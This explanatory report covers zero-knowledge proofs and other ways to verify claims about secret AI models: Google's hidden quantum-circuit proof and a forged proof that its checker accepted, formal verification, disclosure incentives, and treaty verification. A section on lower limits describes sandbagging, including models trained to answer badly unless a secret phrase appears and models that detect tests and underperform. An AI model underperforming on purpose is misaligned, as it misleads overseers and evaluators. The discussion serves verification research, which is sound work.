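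Large amounts of hidden data would also be easy to find. If a developer trained on twice as much data as it declared, seven random checks of the inputs would reveal this with 99% probability. If it trained on 10% more, 49 checks would be enough. By the same formula, finding the extra 0.001% in the contamination example would take about 460,000 checks, so the blueprint is much less useful for checking whether a model was trained on the test.

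All of these figures are projections, and nobody has built the system. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a deployable proof of concept to take about 36 months, compared with six to ten years for special verification chips. They list 13 open problems. The riskiest is proving a backward pass in native floating-point arithmetic for a language model with even a million weights, which nobody has done. If this turns out to be impossible, they would have to redesign the protocol.

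Some measurements support the overhead estimate. Repeatable arithmetic slowed the training of a 7-billion-weight model on eight H100s by 1.6% with texts of 2,048 tokens and by 8.2% with texts of 8,192. Training very large models also requires splitting individual matrix products among the chips in a machine. Existing ways to make that step repeatable reduce communication speed by 64% to 89%, and the faster method that the blueprint proposes doesn't exist yet.

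Honest developers could also fail a check by accident. Chips occasionally corrupt a value without warning, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect 100 to 1,000 such errors in a run of this size. Auditors don't yet have a reliable way to distinguish these errors from deliberate changes.

The blueprint doesn't cover several things that matter for current models:

- mixture-of-experts models, whose routing isn't known in advance
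- reinforcement learning, which developers use to train models to reason
- training spread over several data centres
- traffic between the chips inside one machine, which the auditor's device can't see

The blueprint applies only to pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text, and only to models that use all their weights for every token. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think it can be extended to the rest without changing the basic design. Until someone works out those extensions, the blueprint would leave out most of the training of a model like Mistral Large 4.

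A limit on computing also does little if the developer owns unmonitored computers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all traffic into and out of a cluster as evidence of what it computed, but it explicitly excludes undeclared computers, so inspectors would have to find those by other means.

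## Checking the proof system itself

A verifier who accepts a proof relies on the wording of the statement, the cryptographic assumptions and a good deal of code, instead of the developer's word. The developer relies on the proof to hide the weights. Such reliance can fail. In 2026, Google proved a claim about secret quantum circuits, and about two weeks later a security company made a false proof of a better result, which Google's own checker accepted.

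### Google's hidden circuits

Elliptic-curve cryptography protects most cryptocurrency wallets and a large share of secure web connections. Ordinary computers can't feasibly work out a private key from the public one, but a large enough quantum computer could, using Shor's algorithm. How large it must be depends mainly on how many qubits and Toffoli gates the attack needs. Qubits serve as the machine's memory, and Toffoli gates are the operations that largely determine the running time.

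In March 2026, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues announced two quantum circuits (sequences of quantum operations) for breaking 256-bit keys in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*. One needs at most 1,200 qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other needs at most 1,450 qubits and 70 million gates. These are error-corrected qubits, each made of hundreds of physical ones. The team estimated that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, about a twentieth of the number in earlier estimates, could run either circuit in minutes.

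Google kept the circuits secret to avoid giving attackers a blueprint. It also didn't want to publish the numbers without evidence because, as Google Research explains, unfounded alarm can itself damage confidence in a currency. So it published a zero-knowledge proof made with the SP1 zkVM. An AI developer who wants to prove a benchmark score while keeping the model secret is in much the same position.

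The proof covered one part of the attack, called point addition, which the full attack repeats many times. The program inside the zkVM simulated the hidden circuit on 9,024 inputs, compared each result with the correct one, and checked the numbers of qubits and gates against public limits. A hash of the circuit determined the inputs, so Google couldn't simply pick easy ones. A circuit that gave wrong results on more than 1% of inputs would pass all 9,024 tests with probability at most

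0.99⁹⁰²⁴ ≈ 2⁻¹³⁰.

The proof therefore supported only the claim that the circuit is right on at least 99% of inputs. Shor's algorithm can tolerate occasional errors.

Symbolic Software's *Recommending Post-Quantum Native Design Under Epistemic Duress* points out that the rest of the claim depended on ordinary argument. The full attack uses 28 point additions. Google's limit for the circuit with fewer gates was 2.1 million gates per addition, and figures in Schrottenloher's *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026) imply about 0.2 million more for each addition in the full attack. The total is about 64 million gates, within the stated 70 million. The calculation is simple and uses well-known methods, but the zkVM didn't check it. It also didn't check how errors in the additions combine, or whether anyone can build a machine with 500,000 physical qubits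 and a low enough error rate. Symbolic Software, which advises companies on cryptography, called Google's paper a strong signal but not conclusive evidence.

### A false proof that passed

In April, the security company Trail of Bits published a proof that exploited mistakes in Google's code, and Google's unpatched checker accepted it. The proof was for a circuit with 1,164 qubits, 8.3 million total operations and no Toffoli gates, which appeared to beat both of Google's circuits on every measure. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* explains that the company had made no quantum breakthrough.

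A specialist would have been suspicious of a circuit with no Toffoli gates. A forger who wanted to be believed would presumably have claimed a small improvement instead, and nothing in the proof would have revealed the forgery.

The mistakes were in the program that simulated and measured the circuit, not in the underlying cryptography. The proof correctly established that this program had output those numbers for some hidden input, but the program could output false numbers. The photo editor that Tan and colleagues studied had the same kind of problem, though there the compiler introduced the error.

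Google fixed the program, and the second version of its paper, dated 15 April, mentions the patch. The forgery showed that the original proof was weak evidence on its own, because anyone who found the same mistakes could have made a similar one. It didn't show that Google's claim was false, and Trail of Bits says the scientific claims are unaffected. Fixing a program also changes its identifier, so verifiers have to stop accepting proofs made for the old version.

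A capability claim could fail in the same way. The scoring program reads hidden answers supplied by a developer who wants a high score, so it has to work correctly even on input designed to break it. Ordinary benchmark software doesn't have to, because the person running it normally wants the right result.

Trail of Bits could find the mistakes because Google had published its simulator and thorough instructions. If Google had kept the simulator private, outsiders would have had a valid proof and little chance of discovering the mistakes. A verifier should therefore ask for the source code of everything that runs inside the proof and let specialists try to forge a result before relying on a real one.

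### Open circuits by June

André Schrottenloher, a researcher at the French institute Inria, published similar circuits, with the code, about two months after Google's announcement. They use about 1.5% more qubits and 11% fewer gates than Google's. *ECDSA.Fail* (2026) then reported the results of an open challenge, whose entries had reached lower qubit and gate counts by September.

| Circuit for one point addition | Qubits | Toffoli gates | Published evidence |
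|---|---|---|---|
| Babbush and colleagues, fewest qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million | Zero-knowledge proof |
| Babbush and colleagues, fewest gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million | Zero-knowledge proof |
| Schrottenloher, fewest qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million | The circuit |
| Schrottenloher, fewest gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million | The circuit |
| *ECDSA.Fail* | 1,162 | 1.7 million | Open challenge |

The counting rules differ slightly between the projects, so small differences in the table mean little.

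There is no evidence that the proof gave the secret away. Craig Gidney, who designed Google's circuits, says in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026) that he had found the improvement a year earlier and then met resistance to publishing it. Ivezic (2026) quotes more of the post in *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved*. According to Gidney, the main idea was already in a paper that the team had published in October 2025, and Schrottenloher worked it out from the team's earlier papers.

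Gidney thinks that the secrecy attracted attention and that knowing a solution exists makes it easier to find. He now favours open publication. The announcement may well have sped up the work, but Schrottenloher also had another paper on the same problem at the EUROCRYPT 2026 conference, so he might have succeeded without it. An AI developer should expect a similar effect, because even a proof that hides the weights perfectly shows competitors that the score is achievable.

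Anyone can also examine the open circuits for errors and improve them, whereas readers of Google's proof could only confirm the claim that Google had chosen to make.

### Constants, assumptions and error bounds

For a language model, the exact statement being proved includes many numbers besides the weights. Sable, for example, has lookup tables and rounding settings that affect every answer. Solberg warns that a client must never take the hash of these constants from the server that makes the proofs. A dishonest server could put false values in the exponential table and then produce valid proofs for every answer computed from it. The verifier should recompute the tables from the published rules. It should also convert the text into tokens itself and supply its own random value when the software chooses tokens at random.

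Sable's security theorem assumes that every committed weight lies between −127 and 127, because weights outside this range could make the equations wrap around in the finite field. Anyone can check the range when the weights are public, but a developer who keeps them secret would have to prove it once for each commitment.

Every proof system also has some probability of accepting a false claim. Solberg puts Sable's at 2⁻¹⁰³ per attempt, treating the hash function as perfectly random. This figure accounts for the prover having to do about 2³⁰ hash computations before it learns which positions it must open. By the usual rule, a cheat who can do 2⁶⁴ hash computations succeeds with probability at most 2⁶⁴ × 2⁻¹⁰³ = 2⁻³⁹, or about one in 550 billion.

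Some security assumptions may not hold in the future. Google's published proof used a format called Groth16, whose security depends on elliptic curves. Google notes in its paper that the quantum computers it describes could break those curves. Anyone with such a computer could forge Groth16 proofs, so an old proof would then be convincing only if there were good evidence that it predated the computer. FlashProve uses hash functions instead, and Razzaq reports that Anthropic says this makes it secure against quantum computers. Such security matters most for claims that people may want to check again decades later, such as those made under a treaty.

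### What machine-checked mathematics adds

The security argument for a proof system can run to dozens of pages of algebra and probability, and a single wrong step may let a cheater forge proofs. In formal verification, researchers write the definitions, theorems and proofs in a language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. *ArkLib*, which describes a Lean library of checked proofs about proof systems, argues that these long and fragile security arguments are an ideal use for formal verification.

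Succinct, the company that makes SP1, used Anthropic's Claude to formalize one of its own papers. *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that this uncovered an error within 30 pages of dense mathematics. The original paper had claimed that a protocol was perfectly zero-knowledge, meaning that its proofs contain no information about the secret. In fact, they could contain a negligible amount, and the guarantee held only against verifiers who follow the rules. The difference is small in practice, but human readers had missed it.

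Formal verification also produces exact error bounds. According to *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026), a Lean library called complexitylib contains a checked proof that a cheat defeats GKR with probability at most

(w + Σ 5wᵢ)/|F|.

Here 2^(wᵢ) is the number of additions and multiplications in layer i, w is the corresponding number for the output, and |F| is the size of the field. For 1,000 layers of 2³⁰ operations each and a field of 2¹²⁴ elements, this gives 150,030/2¹²⁴, or about 2⁻¹⁰⁷. But the theorem covers only circuits made of additions and multiplications. A proof for a language model also uses lookups, a commitment to the weights, and questions generated by a hash, and each of these needs its own theorem.

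FlashProve's developers have checked their proof system more thoroughly than most. They used Lean to prove that their protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge, and they released two verifiers, which Pogorelec describes. One is written in C++ and is fast enough for everyday use. The other, written in Lean, is slow but comes with a checked proof that it accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem. The two verifiers agreed on every test proof.

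That agreement is reassuring, but a forger would look for a kind of proof that nobody had thought to test. For an important claim, it makes sense to run the Lean verifier as well, because it should reject a forged proof that exploits a mistake in the C++ code.

The system exists as a paper, a protocol written in Lean and running code, and Anthropic says it doesn't promise that all three match. Someone has to read the Lean theorems and decide whether they mean what the paper claims. The repository includes an interactive tool to help with this. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue more generally in *The proof is in the spec* that a checked proof covers only its own model and specification. As AI makes proofs easier to write, they expect most of the difficulty to be in getting the specification right.

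FlashProve's prover has not been formally verified, which matters more to the developer than to the verifier. A faulty prover can't make a sound verifier accept a false claim, but a mistake in the prover's random masking could reveal information about the developer's weights.

Errors can also occur outside the protocol. Reservoir, Lean's package index, lists a project with proofs that SP1's equations follow the official specification of the processor it imitates. These proofs rule out a class of errors in the zkVM, but they wouldn't have prevented the forgery of Google's proof, which exploited mistakes in the program running on the zkVM.

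Lean's kernel can have bugs too, and AI models have become very good at finding them. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Lean's developers added four more kernels after two rounds of such discoveries in August 2026. One of them comes with its own proof of consistency and checks Lean's main mathematics library in about 100 seconds. Checking is fast enough that a verifier has little reason not to run several independent checkers, which Breitner (2026) recommends in *Riemann con leche* because they are unlikely to share a bug.

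Proving that code correctly implements a protocol may also become easier. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove security properties of the Signal messaging protocol for the unmodified machine code of its main software library. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proofs. People still have to trust the roughly 26,000 lines of definitions that the proofs depend on, which are less than half a percent of the total. The same approach could in principle cover FlashProve's C++ verifier.

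The size of a formal proof is a poor guide to which claims it covers. Song released 28 Lean files for FlashProve-Next, with 696 declarations and no missing steps, but the argument that its newest version hides the weights is still unfinished. Song labels each technical claim by its support, such as a machine-checked proof, a proof on paper, a measurement or an assumption. A verifier could ask every developer to label its claims the same way.

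### What the proof gives away

Most zkML systems hide the weights but not the architecture. For convolutional neural networks, which are used for image recognition, earlier systems reveal the number and order of the layers, the connections between them and the size of their filters. Guo, Guo and colleagues (December 2025) presented a system that hides all of this. The developer commits to the architecture as well as the weights, then proves that the hidden architecture is a valid network. Without that proof, the verifier couldn't be sure that the commitment described a neural network at all.

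Hiding the architecture took surprisingly little extra work. For a batch of 64 inputs to the image classifier VGG-16, proving took 30% longer than with the leading system that reveals the architecture. But VGG-16 is a convolutional network, which is much simpler than a modern language model with attention and experts. Song wants to hide the depth, width and expert structure of language models, but the current version still reveals their rough dimensions and leaves hiding the architecture type to future work.

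A proof's size and arrival time can also reveal secrets, for instance if proofs take longer when the model has done more hidden work. Song therefore requires that neither size nor arrival time depend on anything secret. Ordinary online services already report the number of hidden reasoning tokens, so outsiders would still learn it. Missing proofs can leak information too, as explained earlier.

Without masking, the weights themselves leak a little with every proof. As mentioned earlier, Solberg calculated that about 19,000 Sable proofs would reveal half of the stretched list of weights, which is enough to recover the model. The loss builds up quickly. The list for a column of 2²³ weights has 2²² groups of numbers, and each proof opens 153 of them at random, so after T proofs a client who keeps them all has seen an expected fraction

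1 − e^(−153T/2²²)

of the list. One 500-question test with a proof for each question reveals 1.8% of it, and one exam of 14,042 questions reveals 40%. A developer could therefore lose a secret model partway through its second large exam, and no single proof would look dangerous.

Batching can expose other people's data as well. A batched Sable proof opens values from every text in the batch, and the verifier needs all the prompts to check it. Solberg therefore advises against putting different clients' requests in one batch, unless the verifier is an auditor entitled to see them all. A developer that proves a confidential test alongside ordinary customer requests would have the same problem.

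### A verifier's checklist

1. Write down the exact statement, including the model, the test, the scoring rule and any limits. List every step from that statement to the public claim that depends on ordinary argument.
2. Recompute the public parts yourself, including the tokens, lookup tables, constants and program identifiers. Don't accept their hashes from the prover.
3. Find out which proof system the developer used, which assumptions it needs, how likely it is to accept a false claim, and who ran any secret setup. If the developer won't name the system, treat the result as an announcement.
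4. Get the source code of the verifier and of every program inside the proof. Pay specialists to try to forge a result, and give them time to do it.
5. Run a second, independent verifier if there is one. Recheck any formal proofs with several kernels, and have a person read the theorem statements.
6. Check for patches, and reject proofs made for a withdrawn version.
7. Ask what the proof reveals and how many proofs the developer can safely make from one commitment.

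## Judging a rival's proved claim

Suppose a company publishes a proof that its secret model scored 80% on 500 questions, and a rival, such as a competitor or a foreign government, must decide what to believe. If the proof passed every check on the list above, the questions were new, and the company committed to one model before seeing them, the rival can reasonably believe three things.

- By the date of the commitment, the company had weights that give these answers, at least in their integer version.
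- The model would do about as well on more questions of the same kind. The standard error is 1.79 points, so the one-sided 95% lower limit on the true level is 80 − 1.645 × 1.79, or about 77%.
- The model needs a certain amount of computing per token. Current proof systems disclose the architecture, so the rival can work out this amount and estimate what the model costs to run.

The rival cannot conclude from the proof that the company has no better model, that the model performed as well as it can, that the company trained it, or that customers receive it.

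### At least this good

A developer's capability on a test is the best score it could get with any model it has and any way of using that model. If s(W, e) is the score of weights W under method e, which covers the prompt, the tools and any extra training, then

capability = max s(W, e) over all W and e.

A proof establishes one value of s, which is a lower limit on the maximum. To prove an upper limit, the developer would have to cover every model and every method, and the verifier has no complete list of either.

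The same problem exists throughout arms control. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) points out that a state can show it has a capability by using it, just as the established way to prove it has nuclear weapons is to detonate one. Showing that it lacks a capability may take a lot of varied evidence.

A developer can easily make its model score low on purpose, which is called sandbagging. It can commit to an old checkpoint, agree to a clumsy prompt, or train the model to answer badly unless the prompt contains a secret phrase. The proof would be valid in each case, because the committed weights did give the wrong answers. A model that detects a test might also underperform on it without its developer's knowledge.

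On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones. A rival that had judged either company by a proved score for its best public model would have underestimated what the company had built, even though the score was correct.

A developer can raise the lower limit without releasing the model. In July, Anthropic published two code-breaking results by Claude Mythos, which *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* (2026) describes as still unreleased at the time. The results were an attack on the HAWK digital signature scheme and an improved attack on a weakened version of the AES cipher. A zero-knowledge proof of an ordinary test score could do the same. This may be the best use of such a proof, because outsiders cannot send questions to an unreleased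 model.

### Boasting, reassurance and limits

A proof is well suited to showing that a model is at least as good as a competitor's, because this requires only a lower limit on how good the model is. A company that wants to show this to investors or a foreign government needs to prove just one score on a suitable test.

It is much harder for a developer to reassure a rival that its model is too weak to help someone build a weapon. A proved score of 20% is poor evidence because a strong model could have produced it too. The verifier can improve the evidence by trying to bring out the skill. It would supply prompts and training examples, and the developer would prove that it fine-tuned the committed weights on those examples and that the resulting model still failed. A model that is only pretending to be weak should often show the skill after some of this training. At VeriLoRA's 250 seconds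 per step, proving 1,000 steps for a 13-billion-weight model would take 69 hours on one A100, or about nine days with the slowest commitments. The result would still be evidence about only one model and one set of training examples.

A proof can also help reassure people by showing which model is in use. An evaluator could spend weeks in a secure room studying a model with many methods, and the developer could later prove that customers are getting the same weights. The reassurance would come from the evaluator's judgement, and the proof would show that this judgement applies to the model in service. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, participants gave considerable attention to proving which version of a model is running, which appeared both technically feasible and commercially useful.

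Compliance with a limit is harder still, since the claim covers everything the developer has. Suppose two states agree that neither will train a model scoring above 75% on some dangerous test. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the problem into four checks:

1. The declared uses of computing really took place as described.
2. The declared models and data have the required properties.
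3. The declared data centres did no large undeclared work.
4. There are no large hidden data centres.

A rule that only requires a party to do something, such as run the model it declared, needs just the first check. A rule against having something generally needs all four, and proofs about models help only with the first two. A cheat will try to evade whichever check is weakest. If cryptography would expose 99.9% of false declarations but inspectors would find a hidden data centre only 60% of the time, a cheat will build the hidden data centre and be caught 60% of the time.

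The third and fourth checks rely on accounting for chips. If a state has a known number of chips and can account for almost all their work, little computing power is left for anything secret. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log all their computing and publish how much goes to research on stronger models. They argue that the basic version would not withstand determined cheating, but that additional auditing could limit the error to about 6%.

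If that means 6% of all computing, a company with 100,000 H100s could hide the work of 6,000. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, so 6,000 could repeat that run, taking about 2.7 times as long. This accounting could detect a large secret programme but miss a single training run of that size. *Verification for International AI Governance* adds that secret chip production would make the starting total wrong.

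### Reading silence as weakness

A rival can also learn something from a developer that publishes no proof. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately studied sellers who can withhold facts about a product but cannot lie about them. They found that sceptical buyers can force sellers to disclose nearly everything.

Suppose a developer's model is equally likely to score 50, 60, 70, 80 or 90. The developer knows the score, can prove it for free, and wants readers' estimate of it to be as high as possible. If nobody ever published a proof, readers would estimate 70, the average. A developer with 80 or 90 would do better by proving its score, so readers would learn that an unproved score is 70 or less. The average of the remaining scores is 60, so a developer with 70 would also publish a proof, and the same reasoning then applies to a developer with 60.

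| Scores that stay silent | Readers' estimate after silence | Scores worth proving |
|---|---|---|
| 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 | 70 | 80, 90 |
| 50, 60, 70 | 60 | 70 |
| 50, 60 | 55 | 60 |
| 50 | 50 | None |

In the end, every developer except the weakest has a reason to publish a proof, and readers assume that a developer who doesn't publish one scored 50. Economists call this unravelling. The proofs only have to establish a minimum score. A developer must have scored at least 90 to prove a 90, and readers can safely assume that one who proves an 80 couldn't prove a higher score.

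This conclusion depends on several conditions that often fail for AI models.

**The drawbacks of publishing a proof can outweigh the benefit.** Suppose publishing harms a developer as much as losing 12 points from its score, and readers assume a score of 60 when they see no proof. A developer with an 80 still gains by publishing, since 80 − 12 = 68 is more than 60. A developer with a 70 doesn't, because 58 is less than 60. Developers with scores of 50, 60 and 70 therefore all publish nothing, and their average is 60, which matches what readers assume. The computing for a multiple-choice exam costs about $90, a trivial amount for a large company. Disclosing the architecture could do far more harm, and so could showing competitors that a certain score is possible.

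**The developer may be unable to prove anything.** Suppose half of all developers lack a proof system that works for their model, whatever its score. The half that can prove a score do so if they have 70 or more. The silent group then contains every developer with 50 or 60 and half of those with 70, 80 or 90. Its average is

(50 + 60 + 35 + 40 + 45) / 3.5 ≈ 66.

A developer whose model scores 60 can now stay silent and be assumed to have a model that scores 66. This is roughly the situation for short tests, where proofs exist but few companies have the software. No current system can produce a proof for long agent tasks, so a rival should infer almost nothing from a missing one.

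**The developer wants to look weak.** Suppose a government restricts every model that it thinks would score above 75. Developers now want a low estimate, and one whose model scores 50 would gladly prove it. But a developer whose model scores 90 can also prove a 50, using an old checkpoint, so the proof doesn't change the government's estimate of 70. Unravelling works only when developers want to prove scores that are hard to fake, which for AI models means high scores.

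Developers often have reasons both to show and to play down what their models can do. A company may want customers to think its model is strong and regulators to think it is manageable, and a state may want to deter an enemy without starting a race. Outsiders can therefore easily misread a developer's silence. *Verification for International AI Governance* describes how Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors partly because he feared they would expose his security services. Many governments took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, but searches after the 2003 invasion found no stockpiles.

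### Proving only a pass

A developer can reveal less by proving that its score exceeds a threshold. The effect depends on who sets the threshold.

Suppose a standards body sets the threshold at 75 and accepts no other kind of proof. In the example with five scores, the developers with 80 and 90 pass, and readers estimate 85 for both. The other three stay silent, and readers estimate 60 for each. The unravelling stops there because a developer with a 70 can't distinguish itself from one with a 50. If developers can choose their own threshold, the unravelling starts again. Readers will take "above 75" to mean 80, since a developer with a 90 would have proved "above 85".

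A fixed threshold suits a developer that wants to qualify for a contract without revealing its model's full performance. It also protects other secrets about the model. Baker and colleagues suggest that compliance tests could output only yes or no, because any further output might reveal information about the model.

A threshold proof doesn't let the reader tell a comfortable pass from a lucky one. A model with a true accuracy of 72% has about a 7% chance of passing a 75% threshold on 500 questions. If a developer has ten equally good checkpoints whose errors are independent, at least one will pass about half the time. A careful reader would be suspicious of an exact score of 75.2%, but a threshold proof hides the score. The rule that developers publish a result for every committed model therefore matters even more for threshold proofs.

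### Stolen or copied weights

The proof shows that the developer knows the weights, but someone who stole them could prove the same thing. Two companies with the same weights could each publish a valid proof of the same score. Comparing their published hashes would not reveal the match, because each company would mix its own random number into its hash.

Even without random numbers, the hashes could differ, because a thief can swap two neurons within a layer, along with their connections, and change the table of weights without changing the function it computes. A simple measure of the distance between the two sets of weights would also fail to reveal the copying.

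An owner can prepare a better test in advance by training its model to give unusual replies to a few secret prompts. If it later suspects theft, it can ask the other company to prove how its committed model replies to those prompts. The other company would not know which prompts matter and could not substitute a different model. However, a thief might have removed the unusual replies with further training, so ordinary replies would not rule out theft.

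Copying through a model's outputs is harder to detect. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one, so it never has the original weights. Constantin notes that AI companies have accused rivals of distillation campaigns this year. Proofs of how a model was trained could help, but they don't yet exist for large language models.

How much a model's origin matters depends on the decision. A government worried about cyberattacks next month should treat a stolen model as just as dangerous as one its rival built. But to judge whether the rival can build a better model next year, the government needs to know who developed the current one, and a proved score is weak evidence of that.

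### Whose test and whose software

A high score matters to a rival only if the test measures something the rival cares about. Baker and colleagues warn that a rule such as "scores below Y on a benchmark" may not capture the harm policymakers want to prevent. Proof systems make this problem worse because they can only handle short tests. A developer can prove that its model answers exam questions about computer security, but can't yet prove that the model can spend a day breaking into a network, which probably interests the rival much more.

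Ideally, the rival would write the questions itself, so it could be sure that the developer hasn't trained on them. Other countries still have to trust that the test was fair. The developer also sees the questions, so a state that asks about a particular weapon reveals what it knows and what it fears. *Verification for International AI Governance* recommends that states develop their own tests and keep parts of them secret. It also calls for research on how to show that a private test does what its owner says and has no hidden purpose.

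Two rivals could each write half of the questions and publish a hash of them before the developer commits to its weights. A large gap between the model's scores on the two halves would suggest that one half was unfair or that the model had seen the other. But each side would fully trust only its own 250 questions, and using half as many questions raises the margin of error on a score of 80% from 3.5 points to about 5.

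Software is an easier problem. Constantin reports that Anthropic's model, Claude, helped build FlashProve, so a competitor has good reason not to run the program on trust. It can instead write its own verifier from the published protocol and check the security proofs with its own tools.

Two states in direct contact can remove some further doubts. The verifying state can send its own random questions, which rules out private retries. If each side distrusts the other's standard hash function, the developer can publish commitments made with both. It could then change the weights only by breaking both functions.

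A small team can write a second verifier for a tiny fraction of what it could cost to replace trusted hardware. If the security features of existing chips turn out to be flawed, states may have to replace the chips, and Baker and colleagues put the cost of replacing 4 million H100s at $120 billion.

### Results that anyone can check

Some AI achievements can be checked without a proof about the model. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem in theoretical computer science that had been open since the late 1970s. Scott Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that both came with Lean versions. Anyone can confirm the result by reading the theorem statement and running the checker, without weights, commitments or a secret test.

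Claude improved a bound concerning the zeros of the Riemann zeta function from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic says that two of its mathematicians checked the paper, that two outside experts examined it, and that Claude also wrote a formally verifiable proof. The formal proof matters most to a rival, who can check it without trusting any of those four people.

These results also avoid contamination, since nobody could have trained a model on the answer to an open problem. They are probably the strongest public evidence of what the leading companies' models can do, because a proof that experts had failed to find for more than 40 years is harder to explain away than a score of 95% on an exam.

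Still, a formal proof doesn't show how much the company's mathematicians helped, which model was used, how much computing it took or how many other problems the company failed to solve. A model that solves one in 1,000 problems of this kind has a 63% chance of solving at least one if the company tries 1,000 of them. The result is therefore a lower limit on what the company's people, models and computers can do together.

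A developer could combine the two methods by proving in zero knowledge that a committed model wrote the successful proof in response to a stated prompt. By the earlier rough estimate for Sable, this would take about 200 GPU-hours for a million tokens. The zero-knowledge proof would rule out help that was not in the prompt, but it would not reveal failed attempts.

A time limit would be simpler. The rival could send 100 new problems, stated in Lean, and demand solutions within a day. It could check every answer itself, and no team of mathematicians could do most of the solving in that time. The rival still wouldn't know what computing the developer used, but it would see how many problems the developer failed to solve.

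This approach works only where answers are much easier to check than to find. That includes much of mathematics, parts of code-breaking and the search for software faults. It doesn't cover persuasion, military planning or laboratory biology, where checking an answer may require people or experiments. Publishing faults in real software is dangerous, so a developer might prefer a zero-knowledge proof like Google's.

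### A precedent from nuclear arms control

Rival states have also considered zero-knowledge proofs for physical objects. In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston published *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*. It addresses a disarmament problem in which an inspector wants to know that an object due for dismantling is a real warhead, while the owner wants to keep the design secret.

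The inspector compares the object with a template, a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. The inspector could check whether the two match by sending neutrons through the object and counting how many reach each detector, but the counts would also reveal the design. The owner therefore loads each detector in advance with a secret starting count, chosen so that a genuine warhead brings every detector to the same total.

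Suppose each detector should reach a total of 1,000, and a genuine warhead lets 300 neutrons through to the first detector and 700 to the second. The owner preloads the first with 700 and the second with 300. After the measurement, both read 1,000, and the inspector learns nothing about the design. If a fake lets 450 neutrons through to the first detector, that detector reads 1,150.

The owner could try to load the detectors to suit the fake. To prevent this, the owner must prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspector randomly chooses which set to use for the template and which for the object. If the sets differ, the cheating goes undetected with a probability of at most one half, which falls to at most 1 in 1,024 after ten rounds. This is the same idea as commit-then-challenge, with the loaded detectors as the commitment.

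The protocol has the same main limit. It can show that an object matches a genuine warhead, but not that the owner has no others, so a treaty would still need declared totals and inspections. The two sides also need a template they both trust, which an inspector might get by picking a warhead at random from a deployed missile.

The comparison with warheads does not extend to dismantlement. A state that dismantles a verified warhead has one fewer. But weights are a file, so a state can prove a model's score, delete the model in front of inspectors and keep a copy elsewhere, which no proof about the deleted file can rule out.

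### Proposals for agreements between states

Researchers who study AI agreements have mostly given cryptographic proofs a minor role. In his 2023 proposal for checking large training runs, Yonadav Shavit judged zero-knowledge techniques too slow. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues quote his view that these techniques "cannot efficiently execute computationally intensive programs" such as long training runs on large models. Baker and colleagues had similar doubts in 2025, citing the overhead for training and the loss of secrecy about the architecture.

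Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. One uses security features inside the chips. Two use separate devices, one to record traffic between chips and the other to record physical signs such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. They propose testing secret models on protected chips or in a small computing centre that both sides help to guard. The layers that rely on people need the least preparation, but a state might be able to silence its staff.

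The objection that proofs take too much computation still holds for full training, but FlashProve has weakened it for running a model. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could be one of several tools for checking compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. Constantin gives the example of a regulator checking that a provider's chips serve only approved models.

This would be practical if the regulator required proofs for only a sample of requests. Proving takes 72 to 94 times as much computing as running the model, so proving one request in 10,000 would add less than 1% to the provider's computing. A provider with a billion requests a day would make 100,000 proofs. If 0.01% of its records were false, the chance of the sample missing all of them would be e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. FlashProve's limit of 1,024 tokens would have to rise first, and the regulator would still need to account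 for computing that the provider left out of its records.

A plan of this kind could support a pause in training, with data centres allowed only to run approved models. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification to pace frontier AI*, warns against relying entirely on this approach but does not want researchers to abandon it. The alternative, checking that training stays within agreed limits, is probably harder technically but would let some training continue.

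*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes that devices on the network record evidence and that computers cut off from all networks check random samples of it. Zero-knowledge proofs are the tentative "plan B", for use if they mature and become the better choice. The design needs no chip that both sides trust, which gives it some of the appeal of cryptography. However, both sides would have to protect and inspect the rooms where the checks take place, while anyone can check a proof anywhere.

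Optimists have a good reply to the sceptics on timing, which is that the verification tools must exist before negotiations start. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues support this argument by pointing to the inspection regimes for nuclear and chemical weapons, and to the ban on biological weapons, which came into force in 1975 and still has no verification system. *Verification for International AI Governance* adds that states agreed to ban chemical weapons only after they had spent decades solving the problem of verification.

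The sceptics are right that the technical tools are not ready today. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, reaches the same conclusion. A treaty to pause training now would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. With better tools, operators could turn the data centres back on, which would make such a treaty easier to accept.

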